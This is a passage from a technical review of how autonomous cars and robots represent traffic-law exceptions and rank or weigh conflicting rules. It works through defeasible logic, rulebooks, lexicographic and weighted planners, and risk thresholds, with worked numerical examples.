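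Joyce's tests would not have revealed this. He generated sets of 16 norms with random conflicts and mainly counted how many norms the program kept. The versions without curtailment kept roughly as many as a comparison method that looked for the largest conflict-free set, and he did not test the versions with curtailment. Two of his printed formulas also reverse their intended tie-breakers. The formula meant to favor later norms favors earlier ones, and the formula meant to favor specific norms favors those with fewer conditions. He borrows an example from Horty in which people should not eat with their fingers, but should eat asparagus that way. Under the printed formula, the general ban would override the asparagus exception. These errors are easy to correct, but a similar one in a car's software could reverse its priorities without making any individual rule look wrong.

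### Encoded traffic codes

Overtaking is a natural test for defeasible rules because the law on it consists largely of bans with exceptions. In Queensland, for example, drivers must not overtake on the left except when the vehicle in front is signalling and turning right. *Driving-decision making of autonomous vehicle according to Queensland overtaking traffic rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) encodes these rules in defeasible deontic logic, which combines the two logics described above. It writes the bans as defeasible rules and the exceptions as rules that defeat them.

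Besides exceptions, Bhuiyan and colleagues had to handle vague wording. They thought it almost impossible for an automated car to follow phrases such as "clear view" and "safely overtake" without further interpretation. They therefore linked the rules to an ontology, a structured vocabulary for describing the road and the vehicles on it, which supplies the facts that the rules need. They also used the logic to check a car's driving against the law, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle overtaking under Queensland road rules*.

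In a 2022 case study of an earlier version, they simulated overtaking manoeuvres, tested whether the system could tell when it was safe to overtake, and had experts interpret the simulations. They concluded that the method was effective. This is encouraging evidence that defeasible logic can represent a difficult part of a real traffic code, but weaker evidence about how the system would perform on real roads, because a simulation can give the system the exact position of every vehicle.

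In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) covered much more of the law with a simpler design. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand. They left out rules that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into parts, which gave 313 encoded rules. Any manufacturer's car can consult the resulting adviser. The car sends its beliefs about the road, its intentions and a label for the general context. The adviser returns every action in the matching rules, marked "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it. For example, if a car has its fog lights on in clear weather, the reply includes an instruction that it must switch them off.

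Collenette and colleagues tried the adviser in a simple simulated world with traffic lights, a slow vehicle to overtake and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One simulated car followed all the advice and drove well. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "musts". It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing the slow vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers would have failed it on a driving test. Much of a car's considerate driving evidently depends on the recommendations, so a maker that encoded only the binding rules would leave out a good deal of safe driving.

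The adviser handles exceptions crudely. Each rule is labelled "standard" or "emergency", and the adviser consults only the rules whose label matches the one the car sends. Most rules apply only in standard driving, so a car that signals an emergency because of the timber switches off most of the Highway Code when it needs an exception to only one rule. The adviser also does not check whether its recommendations conflict. Collenette and colleagues leave that to the car and suggest that a "must" should normally take priority over a "should". This would not help in the timber case, because keeping to the correct side of a double line and driving with due care are both legal requirements.

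Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, instead attach exceptions to individual rules by writing a base rule and adding layers of exceptions above it. A survey by Manas and others, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, gives the example of a ban on crossing a solid line, with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. Engineers can add an exception without rewriting the base rule.

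Manas and Paschke use temporal logic, which can express the order of events, for example that a car must stay behind the stop line until the light turns green. A temporal formula could also limit an exception to the time the danger lasts, as the English defence does. They tie the conditions to sensor data and use the formulas to monitor the paths that vehicles take. They report that the method can represent complex rules and handle exceptions in various traffic situations.

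### "Unless" clauses

Robots that work indoors need exceptions based on manners and people's feelings as well as on law. A group of lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, many of them at the University of York, developed SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules for this purpose. Each rule has a trigger and a response, often with a deadline, and may have "unless" clauses that cancel or replace the response. In a standard example, a user asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. But if the undressed user is very distressed, it should open them after all. Each clause overrides the one before it, so the order of the clauses sets their priority.

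The patrol robot could have these two rules:

- When someone behind the door calls for help, open the door within 10 seconds, unless there is smoke, in which case call the fire brigade within 5 seconds.
- When the fire alarm sounds, do not open the door for 10 minutes.

Engineers can check such rules for conflicts before they switch the robot on. A tool translates the rules into a formal model of events and deadlines. A model checker, a program that systematically explores what can happen in a model, then searches for a sequence of events after which the robot can no longer obey both rules. Here it would quickly find one in which the alarm sounds, someone calls for help three seconds later, and the robot detects no smoke. The robot must then open the door within 10 seconds and also keep it closed for almost 10 minutes. The tool can show the designers this sequence, but they have to decide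 which rule takes priority, and they may have to ask the building's owner.

Comparing rules two at a time can miss a conflict that involves three of them, but later tools for SLEEC rules can check a whole set together. They also check for redundant rules, which add nothing to the others. Redundant rules are harmless to the robot, but an engineer may change one copy and overlook the other. Rules 226 and 236 of the Highway Code, for example, both require drivers to switch off their fog lights when visibility improves. Collenette and colleagues encoded both so that readers could compare the program with the original text.

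Some exceptions can be written automatically. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) describes a police robot that sees a child smoking where smoking is forbidden. One of the people who set its rules wants it to call the police about any illegal activity. Another wants it to call the parents if the offender is a child, and everyone agrees that it should not do both. The paper's algorithm treats the more specific rule as an exception and narrows the general one, so the robot calls the police only about adults. If the two people had disagreed about illegal activity in general, neither rule would have been more specific, and the algorithm could not have written an exception.

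### Checking the reasons afterwards

Written exceptions make it much easier to investigate a departure from a rule. If a car crosses the line under R2, its log can record the rule and the evidence for each condition. If an investigator finds that the opposite lane was occupied, the car's perception was at fault. If every condition held and crossing was still a bad idea, R2 needs rewriting. In their tests, Collenette and colleagues could similarly tell whether a car had broken a rule because of a false belief or because it had ignored the advice. A regulator could run such tests without seeing the maker's source code.

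The log is useful only if it records the car's actual beliefs. Collenette and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars behaved differently under test conditions. The stated reason must also be the one that produced the manoeuvre. A monitor like Manas and Paschke's can classify a crossing as justified even if a neural network selected it without using R2. To rule this out, engineers would have to make the car check R2 before it crosses and block the manoeuvre if the rule's conditions aren't met.

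Researchers disagree about whether a car has time for this. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) argue in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* that legal reasoning in a moving car would take too much computation for split-second decisions. They would rather use it to advise engineers at the design stage. However, Collenette and colleagues' adviser answered a query containing fifteen beliefs in about a millisecond on a desktop computer. That is fast enough for the timber example, although the adviser only looks up matching rules and does not resolve conflicts between them. R2 also requires very little reasoning, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

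### Conditions the sensors do not supply

Establishing whether an exception's conditions hold is harder. A car's sensors supply positions, speeds and shapes, from which the car must infer whether something counts as an "emergency", "with caution" or "stalled". A stalled vehicle and one waiting at the back of a queue look the same for the first few seconds, and a car that confuses them could use the exception for stalled vehicles to drive past the queue on the wrong side of the road. Collenette and colleagues' adviser avoids this problem by leaving the car to decide whether it is in an emergency. The exception then works only if the car decides correctly, and the rules give no guidance on how to decide.

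McLachlan and colleagues trace the difficulty to how traffic law developed. Rules for manufacturers, such as those on brake design, are precise and fairly easy to translate into code. Rules for drivers use vague terms such as "reasonable care", because lawmakers could rely on drivers to understand the situation. A driverless car has to follow the rules for drivers using equipment built under the rules for manufacturers. Engineers can replace a vague term with measurements, as R2 does when it requires a clear lane, but they still have to decide how much empty road counts as clear.

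Even a small difference in how a condition is named can stop a rule from applying. In Collenette and colleagues' printed example, the fog-light rule contains the condition "visibilityClear", while the car's query contains "visibility_clear". The programming language they use would treat these as unrelated facts and would not apply the rule. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, and testing would catch it. But a mismatch in a rarely used exception could go unnoticed for years, until a car failed to apply the exception when it should have.

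### Combinations and cases nobody listed

Exceptions that are reasonable individually can be dangerous together. Suppose a car may cross a double line to pass a cyclist, and may briefly exceed the speed limit to finish overtaking. A car that uses both is speeding on the wrong side of a road where the line probably marks a blind hill. The people who wrote each exception may never have considered the other. The 313 rules in the Highway Code adviser form 48,828 pairs and about five million groups of three. A computer can check that many combinations, but whether two rules conflict often depends on speeds and distances, so there are many more cases to check. The 2025 survey lists rare interactions between obscure rules as an unsolved problem, and notes that most research has encoded only part of a traffic code.

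The methods for resolving conflicts do not always settle these combinations. Under Olson and colleagues' calculus, the ban on crossing the line to overtake stays in force when a later rule permits crossing to avoid a collision. But a car might cross for both reasons at once, if it is overtaking a tractor that swerves towards it. The calculus no longer derives a ban on that crossing, but it does not derive a permission either. Designers should refer such gaps to whoever approves the exceptions, and should not let the software assume that anything without a ban is allowed.

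Hart's point that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances also applies to R2. Suppose the road in front of the car collapses and leaves a deep hole. R2 allows the car to cross the line only if a collision is ahead, and software that defines a collision as contact with an object may not count a hole. It would then correctly derive that the car must not cross, and the car would drive into the hole. Engineers could add holes to R2, or replace its list with a single condition, that staying in the lane would cause serious injury and crossing would not. The single condition would cover the hole, but the software would then have to predict and compare the outcomes of both manoeuvres itself.

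## How can a machine rank or weigh conflicting rules?

A car that relies on a written list of exceptions may drive into a hole if the list omits holes. Engineers can instead program it to predict the outcomes of staying in its lane and of crossing the line, score both, and choose the better one. The score has to cover everything the designers care about, including injuries, road markings, and passenger comfort. They can combine these in a weighted sum, which multiplies each violation by a weight and adds the results. Or they can use a strict ranking, in which a lower rule matters only when the options tie on every higher one.

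### A cleaning robot with four norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, tried out weights on a simulated cleaning robot. Each norm consists of a weight and a formula in temporal logic. The robot has four norms:

- Keep every room clean (weight 1).
- Do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure people or let them be injured (weight 40,000).

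The formula for the cleaning norm is G(rooms clean), where G means "always". The robot cannot satisfy it, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. Every behaviour therefore has zero probability of satisfying all four formulas, so a planner that maximised this probability would have no basis for choosing. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend a norm for one time step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The norm applies again at the next step unless the robot suspends it again, which adds another penalty. The robot picks the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty, where a penalty at each step counts 99% as much as it would have one step earlier.

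When cleaning is the only norm, the robot works until its battery is low and then recharges, because a short break carries a smaller penalty than a dead battery and permanently dirty rooms. The other tests involve conflicting norms. In one, a puddle that would damage the robot takes three steps to evaporate. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, compared with 200 for vacuuming up the water, so the robot waits and cleans the other room if it needs cleaning.

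Broken glass does not evaporate, and it injures the person if they walk into the room, which they do with a probability of 0.125 at each step. Leaving the glass for one step has an expected penalty of 1 + (0.125 × 40,000) = 5,001. The robot vacuums it up because the resulting damage has a penalty of only 200.

In the last test, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. The robot takes one step to reach them, and there is an 80% chance that they are still on the call by then. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a penalty of 100 (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …). The total of 103.96 is still below 200, so the robot warns the person and leaves the glass where it is.

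Anyone can check these trade-offs. Damage to the robot counts as much as a 0.5% chance of injury (200 ÷ 40,000), so the robot accepts damage to remove any greater risk. But the last result is sensitive to the discount rate. If the robot counted each step at 99.5% of the one before, leaving the glass would count as 200 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum it up and damage itself. It is hard to see why half a percentage point should change what the robot does, and Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that discounting future wrongs is debatable. Their method also requires all the probabilities in advance, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

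Temporarily suspending a rule would suit the patrol robot. If the "Keep closed" sign had a modest weight and the duty to help a trapped person had a large one, the robot would open the door. It would also have a reason to close the door afterwards, because every further second it stayed open would add to the penalty for breaking the rule.

### Minimum-violation planning

With a strict ranking, designers don't have to choose weights. Roboticists have used rankings since the early 2010s in minimum-violation planning. An ordinary planner searches for a path that meets every requirement and reports failure if there is none, which is little help when a car is already heading for an obstacle. A minimum-violation planner instead returns the path that breaks the rules least.

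Many of these planners compare paths in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because "a" comes before "b", whatever the later letters are. Similarly, if avoiding collisions ranks first, a path without a collision beats a path with one, however long it spends on the wrong side of the line.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe where minimum-violation planning fits into a car's software. The car first looks for a path that obeys every rule, and may try to repair one that doesn't. If that fails, it looks for the path with the least violation. Because this path breaks rules on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automatic check approve it. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre designed at least to avoid a collision. When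 the car is facing the timber, only an automatic check would be fast enough, and no manoeuvre within the lane avoids the collision.

### How rulebooks work

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* sets out a more flexible kind of ranking, which Andrea Censi and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's driverless cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a violation metric, a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome is a whole course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road.

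Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour to explain why a metric should measure how badly a car breaks a rule. If the metric were 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that had to exceed the limit for a moment would have no further reason to slow down. They suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess.

The multiplied version also has a flaw. A car that drives at 46 for ten seconds and 65 for one second scores 11 × 20 = 220, the same as a car that drives at 65 for all eleven seconds. Adding up the excess second by second would give 30 for the first car and 220 for the second. Details like this matter because the car is programmed to reduce whatever score its designers choose.

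For collisions with people, the suggested metric is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking as hard as possible reduces that energy, so it still counts as better even when the car can't avoid hitting someone. A rulebook has no category of impossible or inadmissible outcomes, so the car can use it to choose even when every option is terrible.

Designers can rank one rule above another, give two rules the same rank, or leave a pair unranked. The priorities then determine which outcomes are better. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. In symbols, with r and r′ as rules:

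x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is some r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Suppose the ban on collisions ranks above the ban on crossing the double line. Crossing violates the line rule more than braking does, but it violates the higher-ranked collision rule less, so crossing is at least as good as braking. The reverse does not hold, because braking violates the collision rule more and does not do better on any rule ranked above it, so crossing is strictly better. When the designers rank all the rules in a single order, with no ties, the definition gives the lexicographic order.

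A rulebook can leave some choices open when it doesn't rank every pair of rules. In another of the paper's examples, a stationary vehicle blocks part of the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The rule to get past the vehicle ranks highest, and the rule to keep the path short ranks lowest. Between them are the rules to keep a safe clearance and to stay in lane, which the designers have not ranked against each other. The rulebook therefore rules out stopping and ranks a short crossing above a long one, but it does not determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross.

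Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it lets engineers settle details that the people who wrote the specification do not care about. But if the boundary is a double solid line, the decision to cross it is more than a detail, and a regulator would want to know who made it.

### Refining a rulebook

Designers can refine a general rulebook, perhaps one that several countries share, and one of three ways to do so is to rank two rules it leaves unranked. When nuTonomy's engineers ranked clearance above staying in lane, their test car's planner chose a path across the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle. With the opposite ranking, it chose a tighter path within the lane.

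Second, engineers can merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding them with positive weights. In one test, engineers merged rules against changing lanes close to a junction and against sharp turns, and the weight they chose affected where the car changed lanes. Rulebooks can therefore contain weighted sums, but a sum within one rank can never outweigh a higher-ranked rule.

Third, they can add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that each of these refinements preserves every strict preference already in the rulebook. If crossing into an empty lane was better than hitting the timber before the refinement, it still is afterwards.

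A new rule added anywhere else could reverse earlier preferences. This is awkward for lawmakers, because new traffic laws are often about safety and belong near the top of the ranking. If a province banned cars from crossing a line near a school and wanted the ban to outrank most other rules, engineers could not rely on the proof and would have to recheck earlier choices made under the rulebook.

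At the time of the paper, nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules for a limited area. Its engineers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They could learn some priorities from data, but thought national regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability.

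### The timber in numbers

A weighted sum and a lexicographic order often agree. To see where they differ, suppose the collision rule measures how fast the car hits the timber, in metres per second, and the line rule measures how many seconds the car spends over the double line. The weighted sum gives 15 points to each metre per second of impact speed and 10 points to each second over the line. The lexicographic order puts collisions first. The opposite lane is empty throughout, and crossing the line always avoids the timber.

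| Case | Impact speed if the car brakes in its lane | Time over the line if it crosses | Weighted sum for braking and crossing | Choice by weighted sum | Choice by lexicographic order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approach | 10 m/s | 2 s | 150 and 20 | Cross | Cross |
| Slow approach | 1 m/s | 2 s | 15 and 20 | Brake | Cross |
| Long spill | 10 m/s | 25 s | 150 and 250 | Brake | Cross |

In the slow approach, the weighted sum gives the better answer. A collision at walking pace scratches the bumper, and few people would want a car to enter the opposite lane to avoid that. The lexicographic order sends the car into the opposite lane because it ranks any collision, however gentle, as worse than none.

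In the long spill, the truck has dropped timber along about 300 metres of the lane, and the car needs 25 seconds to pass it at 12 metres per second. Under the weighted sum, the car now hits the timber at 36 kilometres per hour, because the total penalty for time on the wrong side exceeds the penalty for the crash. The lexicographic order gives the right answer, since no amount of time over the line can outweigh the crash.

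The designers can't correct the sum by changing the collision weight. With the line's weight fixed at 10, the collision weight would have to be above 25 for the car to cross in the long spill, but below 20 for it to brake in the slow approach. Halder and colleagues complain more generally that weights depend heavily on the situation and take a lot of tuning.

Here, however, a better metric would solve the problem. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so the designers could square the impact speed before applying the weight of 15. Braking would then score 15 in the slow approach and 1,500 in the other two cases, and the weighted sum would give a sensible answer in all three.

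Squaring does not help the lexicographic order, because the square of 1 is still more than zero. The designers could instead stop counting impacts below 1.5 metres per second as violations, so that braking and crossing tie on the collision rule and the rule about the line determines the choice. But an impact at 1.6 metres per second would still outweigh any amount of time over the line.

Halder and colleagues give a similar example, in which an option that violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100 beats one that violates them by 3.006 and 2. The winning option is only trivially better on the higher rule and much worse on the lower one. They propose sorting violations into bands so that small differences count as ties. This helps only where the designers can say which differences are small.

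Given these numbers, it makes sense to rank serious injury strictly above road markings, and to use weights or broad bands for scratches, delays and discomfort. Designers still have to decide how likely an injury must be before it counts, a question Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks address.

### Ranking collisions by blame

A designer can also split the collision rule in two. In the fault-based version of a rulebook, avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that someone else causes. This ranking kept nuTonomy's test car in its lane when it had to hit either a wrong-way driver there or a vehicle in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time because it was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, and the two vehicles appeared only about 12 metres ahead.

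Both vehicles in the test were moving towards the car at only 1 metre per second. These figures imply that the car would be travelling at about 4 metres per second on impact if it stayed in its lane, and only slightly slower if it swerved. But a strict ranking by fault puts no limit on the extra harm the car will accept. The car would let a wrong-way driver hit it head-on at 25 metres per second rather than scrape a parked van at 2, if the scrape would be its own fault.

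The fault-based rulebook gives the wrong result when the child runs into the road. If a court would blame the child for running out but would blame the car for scraping the empty van, a car following the rulebook would hit the child. A machine can reasonably consider blame when the harms are similar, since people who drive lawfully should not have to bear the consequences of someone else's recklessness, but it should not put blame ahead of preventing serious injury.

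A better rulebook would rank serious harm to people first and blame below it. It would have to group harm into broad bands, because two collisions almost never cause exactly equal harm, and without bands blame would almost never affect the choice. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their example of a full set of rule groups for an urban taxi, so their fault-based rulebook seems to be an illustration, not a complete proposal.

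### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Censi and colleagues claim that their fault-based example "fully captures" the idea of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed this model in 2017. It defines in advance when a car is driving dangerously and what it must do about it. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

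d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the following car's speed, t its response time, a the most it might accelerate before responding, and b the braking it guarantees afterwards. The car ahead has speed u and brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. A car that keeps this distance will not hit the car ahead, provided the assumptions about braking and response hold. If someone cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car must brake. If it responds correctly and a collision still occurs, the car is not at fault under the model.

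The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model determines which collisions would be the car's fault and how the car can avoid causing them. The fault-based rulebook compares collisions already sorted by fault, for cases where the car can no longer avoid them all. A designer could use the model's distances to define "at fault" in a rulebook, but the ranking alone does not reproduce the model.

Mobileye's published principles also require a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. This favours crossing into the empty lane to avoid the timber. It works less well for the child and the parked van, because scraping the van would be another crash. The duty-of-care policy of D'Amato and colleagues had the same problem, and the same remedy would work here, which is to treat property damage differently from injury to people.

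### Constraint or cost

Before engineers rank or weigh a traffic rule, they have to decide whether the car may break it at all. Gerdes and his Stanford colleague Sarah Thornton described this as choosing whether to treat a traffic law as a constraint or a cost. A constraint rules out every path that breaks the law, while a cost keeps those paths available but makes them less attractive. Thornton and Gerdes connected constraints with duty-based ethics and costs with consequence-based ethics.

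If the double line is a constraint, the car has to hit the timber. If crossing the line only carries a penalty, the car can cross to avoid the timber, but if the penalty is low enough, it might also cross to save a few minutes by passing a tractor. A strict ranking avoids both results by placing collision avoidance above obeying the line and travel time below it, so the car may cross to avoid a crash but not to save time.

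In Raz's terms, a constraint works like an exclusionary reason and a cost works like an ordinary reason. Under the ranking, the machine considers hurry only when choosing between paths that comply equally well with the line rule, so hurry is effectively excluded from the decision to cross the line, but danger is not.

Constraints also cause trouble when a car can't satisfy them all, because the planner may then return no plan. Engineers can avoid this by reserving constraints for physical limits, such as how sharply the car can steer, and penalizing violations of the driving rules instead. A high enough rank or weight will still make the car obey a rule in nearly every situation, and the planner can still return a plan in the rest.

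### A lexicographic planner from April 2026

Halder and colleagues ranked 12 rules in a single order. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, which makes it possible to calculate how far a path satisfies or violates each one. Limits on the car's speed and steering angle come first, followed by avoiding collisions, making way for ambulances, keeping safe distances and staying in lane. Giving way at intersections is seventh, comfort eleventh and keeping to a schedule twelfth. The list contains no rule about traffic lights. This planner would cross the line to avoid the timber, because avoiding collisions ranks second and staying in lane sixth.

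Planners usually handle a strict ranking one rule at a time. The planner minimizes violation of the highest-ranked rule, fixes that result as a constraint, and moves on to the next rule, so twelve rules require twelve searches. Halder and colleagues use a single search instead by combining all the violations into one number, in which each rule has its own digits.

They illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle in the lane and three rules. In order of priority, the rules are to avoid collisions (scored 0 or 1), make progress (0 to 6) and stay in lane (0 to 3). The combined score is 32 times the collision score, plus 4 times the progress score, plus the lane score. The best path passes the vehicle and returns to its lane, scoring 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. A path that stays in lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that ends in a collision scores 48.

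This weighted sum always gives the same order as the strict ranking, because the two lower rules can add at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27 points, which is less than the 32 points for a collision. The method works because every rule has a highest possible score. In the long spill, the seconds over the line had no upper limit, so they could outweigh the crash.

How the planner measured violations mattered as much as how it ranked the rules. The standard measure in signal temporal logic records only the worst moment, so a car that crosses the lane boundary and soon returns scores the same as one that strays equally far and stays there. Halder and colleagues added duration to the measure. When they tried a measure based on duration alone, the simulated car left the road to make way for an ambulance and failed to return.

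In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner took an average of 0.38 seconds to find a path, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. The rule-by-rule method, as implemented for this test, also failed to find any path in 51.3% of scenarios because its constraints ruled out every path it had sampled. Where both methods succeeded, their paths were almost equally good.

This is a large improvement, but a car travelling at 12 metres per second still covers about 4.6 metres in 0.38 seconds. The times were measured on a powerful workstation, and the planner has not yet driven a real car.

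The collision rule has a more serious weakness, which is that it records only whether a collision happens. Once a crash is certain, braking before impact does not improve the car's score on that rule. Another rule might favour braking, but the planner could also choose a faster impact to improve its score for staying in lane or keeping to its schedule. Halder and colleagues note that designers can use finer scores. Designers should do so for collisions, using a measure such as impact speed or the energy transferred to people.

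### A real-time controller from July 2026

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that gives up a strict ranking of rules for faster computation. Most of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Ten times a second, the controller makes a new plan for the next three seconds. It sorts its driving rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It can break any of these rules, including the rule against collisions, but each violation carries a penalty. Only physical limits, such as maximum acceleration and steering angle, are treated as constraints.

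The penalty for breaking a rule is the square of the violation multiplied by the weight of the rule's tier, which is 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. These weights strongly favour safety but do not guarantee that it comes first. Squaring also makes the penalties for very small violations tiny. The controller tries to keep 3 metres from other vehicles, and its formulas imply that coming 2 millimetres too close adds about the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 0.4 metres per second. Trading one for the other is harmless here, but a strict ranking would never allow a safety violation in order to avoid speeding.

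To test the controller, Hajieghrary and colleagues built an evaluator with 25 rules, ranked from level 10 (most important) to level 0. The two 2026 systems rank the same concerns as follows.

| Concern | Planner by Halder and colleagues | Controller by Hajieghrary and colleagues | Their 25-rule evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Second of 12 rules | First of four tiers | Level 10 for pedestrians and cyclists, 9 for vehicles |
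| Traffic lights | No rule | Second tier | Level 7 |
| Comfort | Eleventh of 12 rules | Third tier | Levels 1 and 0 |

The controller was tested in 150 simulated scenarios based on recordings of real traffic and compared with a replay of the human driver. On the 16 safety and regulatory rules that do not depend on copying the human's path, the controller complied 93.6% of the time and the replay 93.7%. Two other automated planners complied 91.8% and 91.5% of the time. The controller did worse than the human on some individual rules. For example, it scored 2.9 percentage points lower on staying off surfaces that cars should not drive on. On traffic lights, it scored 98.1% and the human 97.8%.

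The 2.2% figure does not mean the human ran red lights that often, because the evaluator counts a violation whenever a car moves faster than 1 metre per second within 15 metres of a red light. A driver who rolls up to the line and stops there therefore breaks the rule. The evaluator also counts time when a rule does not apply as compliance, which makes every driver look more compliant. The scores are useful for comparing drivers on the same roads, but they do not show how safe any of them is.

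When all four tiers had equal weights, the controller's shortfall against the human on those 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million increased the shortfall to 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the differences between the weights, not from large weights in general. The benefit was small, however, and the team designed both the controller and the evaluator.

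The controller usually needed 28 milliseconds to make a plan, but the slowest plan took 5.74 seconds. With a 90-millisecond limit, the longest wait fell to 104 milliseconds, and in 11.9% of cases the controller ran out of time and used the best plan it had found so far. This happened most often in the most difficult scenes, where a good plan matters most. Hajieghrary and colleagues do not claim that the controller is formally safe or always meets its deadline.

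The controller would probably get past the timber, but only because neither it nor the evaluator has a rule against crossing a solid line, and the evaluator treats the opposite lane as ordinary road surface. The controller's rule about staying near its planned route would discourage a wide swerve, but it would do so equally if the line were broken. Its designers would have to add a rule for the double line and decide how heavily to penalize crossing it before the controller could weigh the line against a collision.

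## What should a machine do when it is unsure that harm is coming?

In the timber example, the car could measure everything it needed. Usually, though, a car's sensors and predictions give it only probabilities, and the probability of a collision is almost never zero. Suppose a pedestrian on the pavement has a one-in-a-million chance of tripping into the car's path, and driving partly over the double line would halve the chance of hitting them. If avoiding collisions strictly outranked every other rule, the car would cross the line for every pedestrian it passed, and it would never set off if staying parked carried an even lower risk.

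Moral theories that rank some reasons strictly above others face the same difficulty. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three replies. The first counts any chance of violating the higher reason, which makes the theory absurdly demanding. The second counts only certain violations, so the higher reason almost never applies. The third sets a threshold probability above which the higher reason takes over. Huemer objects that two acts can each fall below the threshold but together exceed it, so each is permissible but doing both is not. Courts face this problem when they try to avoid punishing the innocent. They could convict nobody if they required absolute certainty, but with any lower standard they will almost certainly convict some innocent people over the years.

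Huemer's argument is a problem for strict rankings in general, but Lee-Stronach (2017) replies in *Moral priorities under risk* that they can give satisfactory guidance once their defenders use more tools from decision theory. For a driverless car, a threshold is the most practical of the three replies, provided that the designers deal with how small risks add up.

### Risk measures and thresholds

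An ordinary rulebook can score a drive only after it has happened. In March 2026, Wongpiromsarn extended rulebooks to plans. For each path the car could take, the software predicts how other people might respond and how likely each response is. A rule then has a range of possible violation scores for that path, and a risk measure turns the range into one number. Four measures are common:

- The expected value is the average score, with each score weighted by its probability.
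- The worst case is the highest score that could occur.
- The value at risk at 99% is the lowest score that the outcome has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. It takes no account of how bad the other 1% is.
- The conditional value at risk at 99% is, roughly, the average score in the worst 1% of outcomes.

Each rule also has a threshold, and only risk above it counts:

risk-aware score = max(risk − threshold, 0).

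Every path below the threshold scores zero, so these paths tie and the lower rules decide between them. With a suitable threshold, the car stays in its lane and ignores the one-in-a-million chance that the pedestrian trips. Designers can choose a different measure and threshold for each rule, such as a cautious measure for collisions and a simple average for comfort.

### Four ways to pass a group of pedestrians

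Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 metres per second on a two-lane road, with a group of pedestrians walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 98% chance that nobody will enter the road, whatever the car does, and a 0.1% chance that somebody will enter it regardless, for example by tripping. There is a 0.9% chance that somebody will take any slowing as an invitation to cross, and a 1% chance that somebody will cross only if the car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared.

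The car can hold its speed, slow gently at 1 metre per second squared, brake hard at 4.5, or hold its speed and move 1 metre sideways. Moving sideways leaves enough room to miss anyone who steps out. The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and its violation metric is the square of the impact speed. Lane-keeping comes second, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, with neither ranked above the other.

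| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Collision score if it does | Expected collision score | Violations of lower rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow 1.77 |
| Brake hard | 0 | None | 0 | Traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
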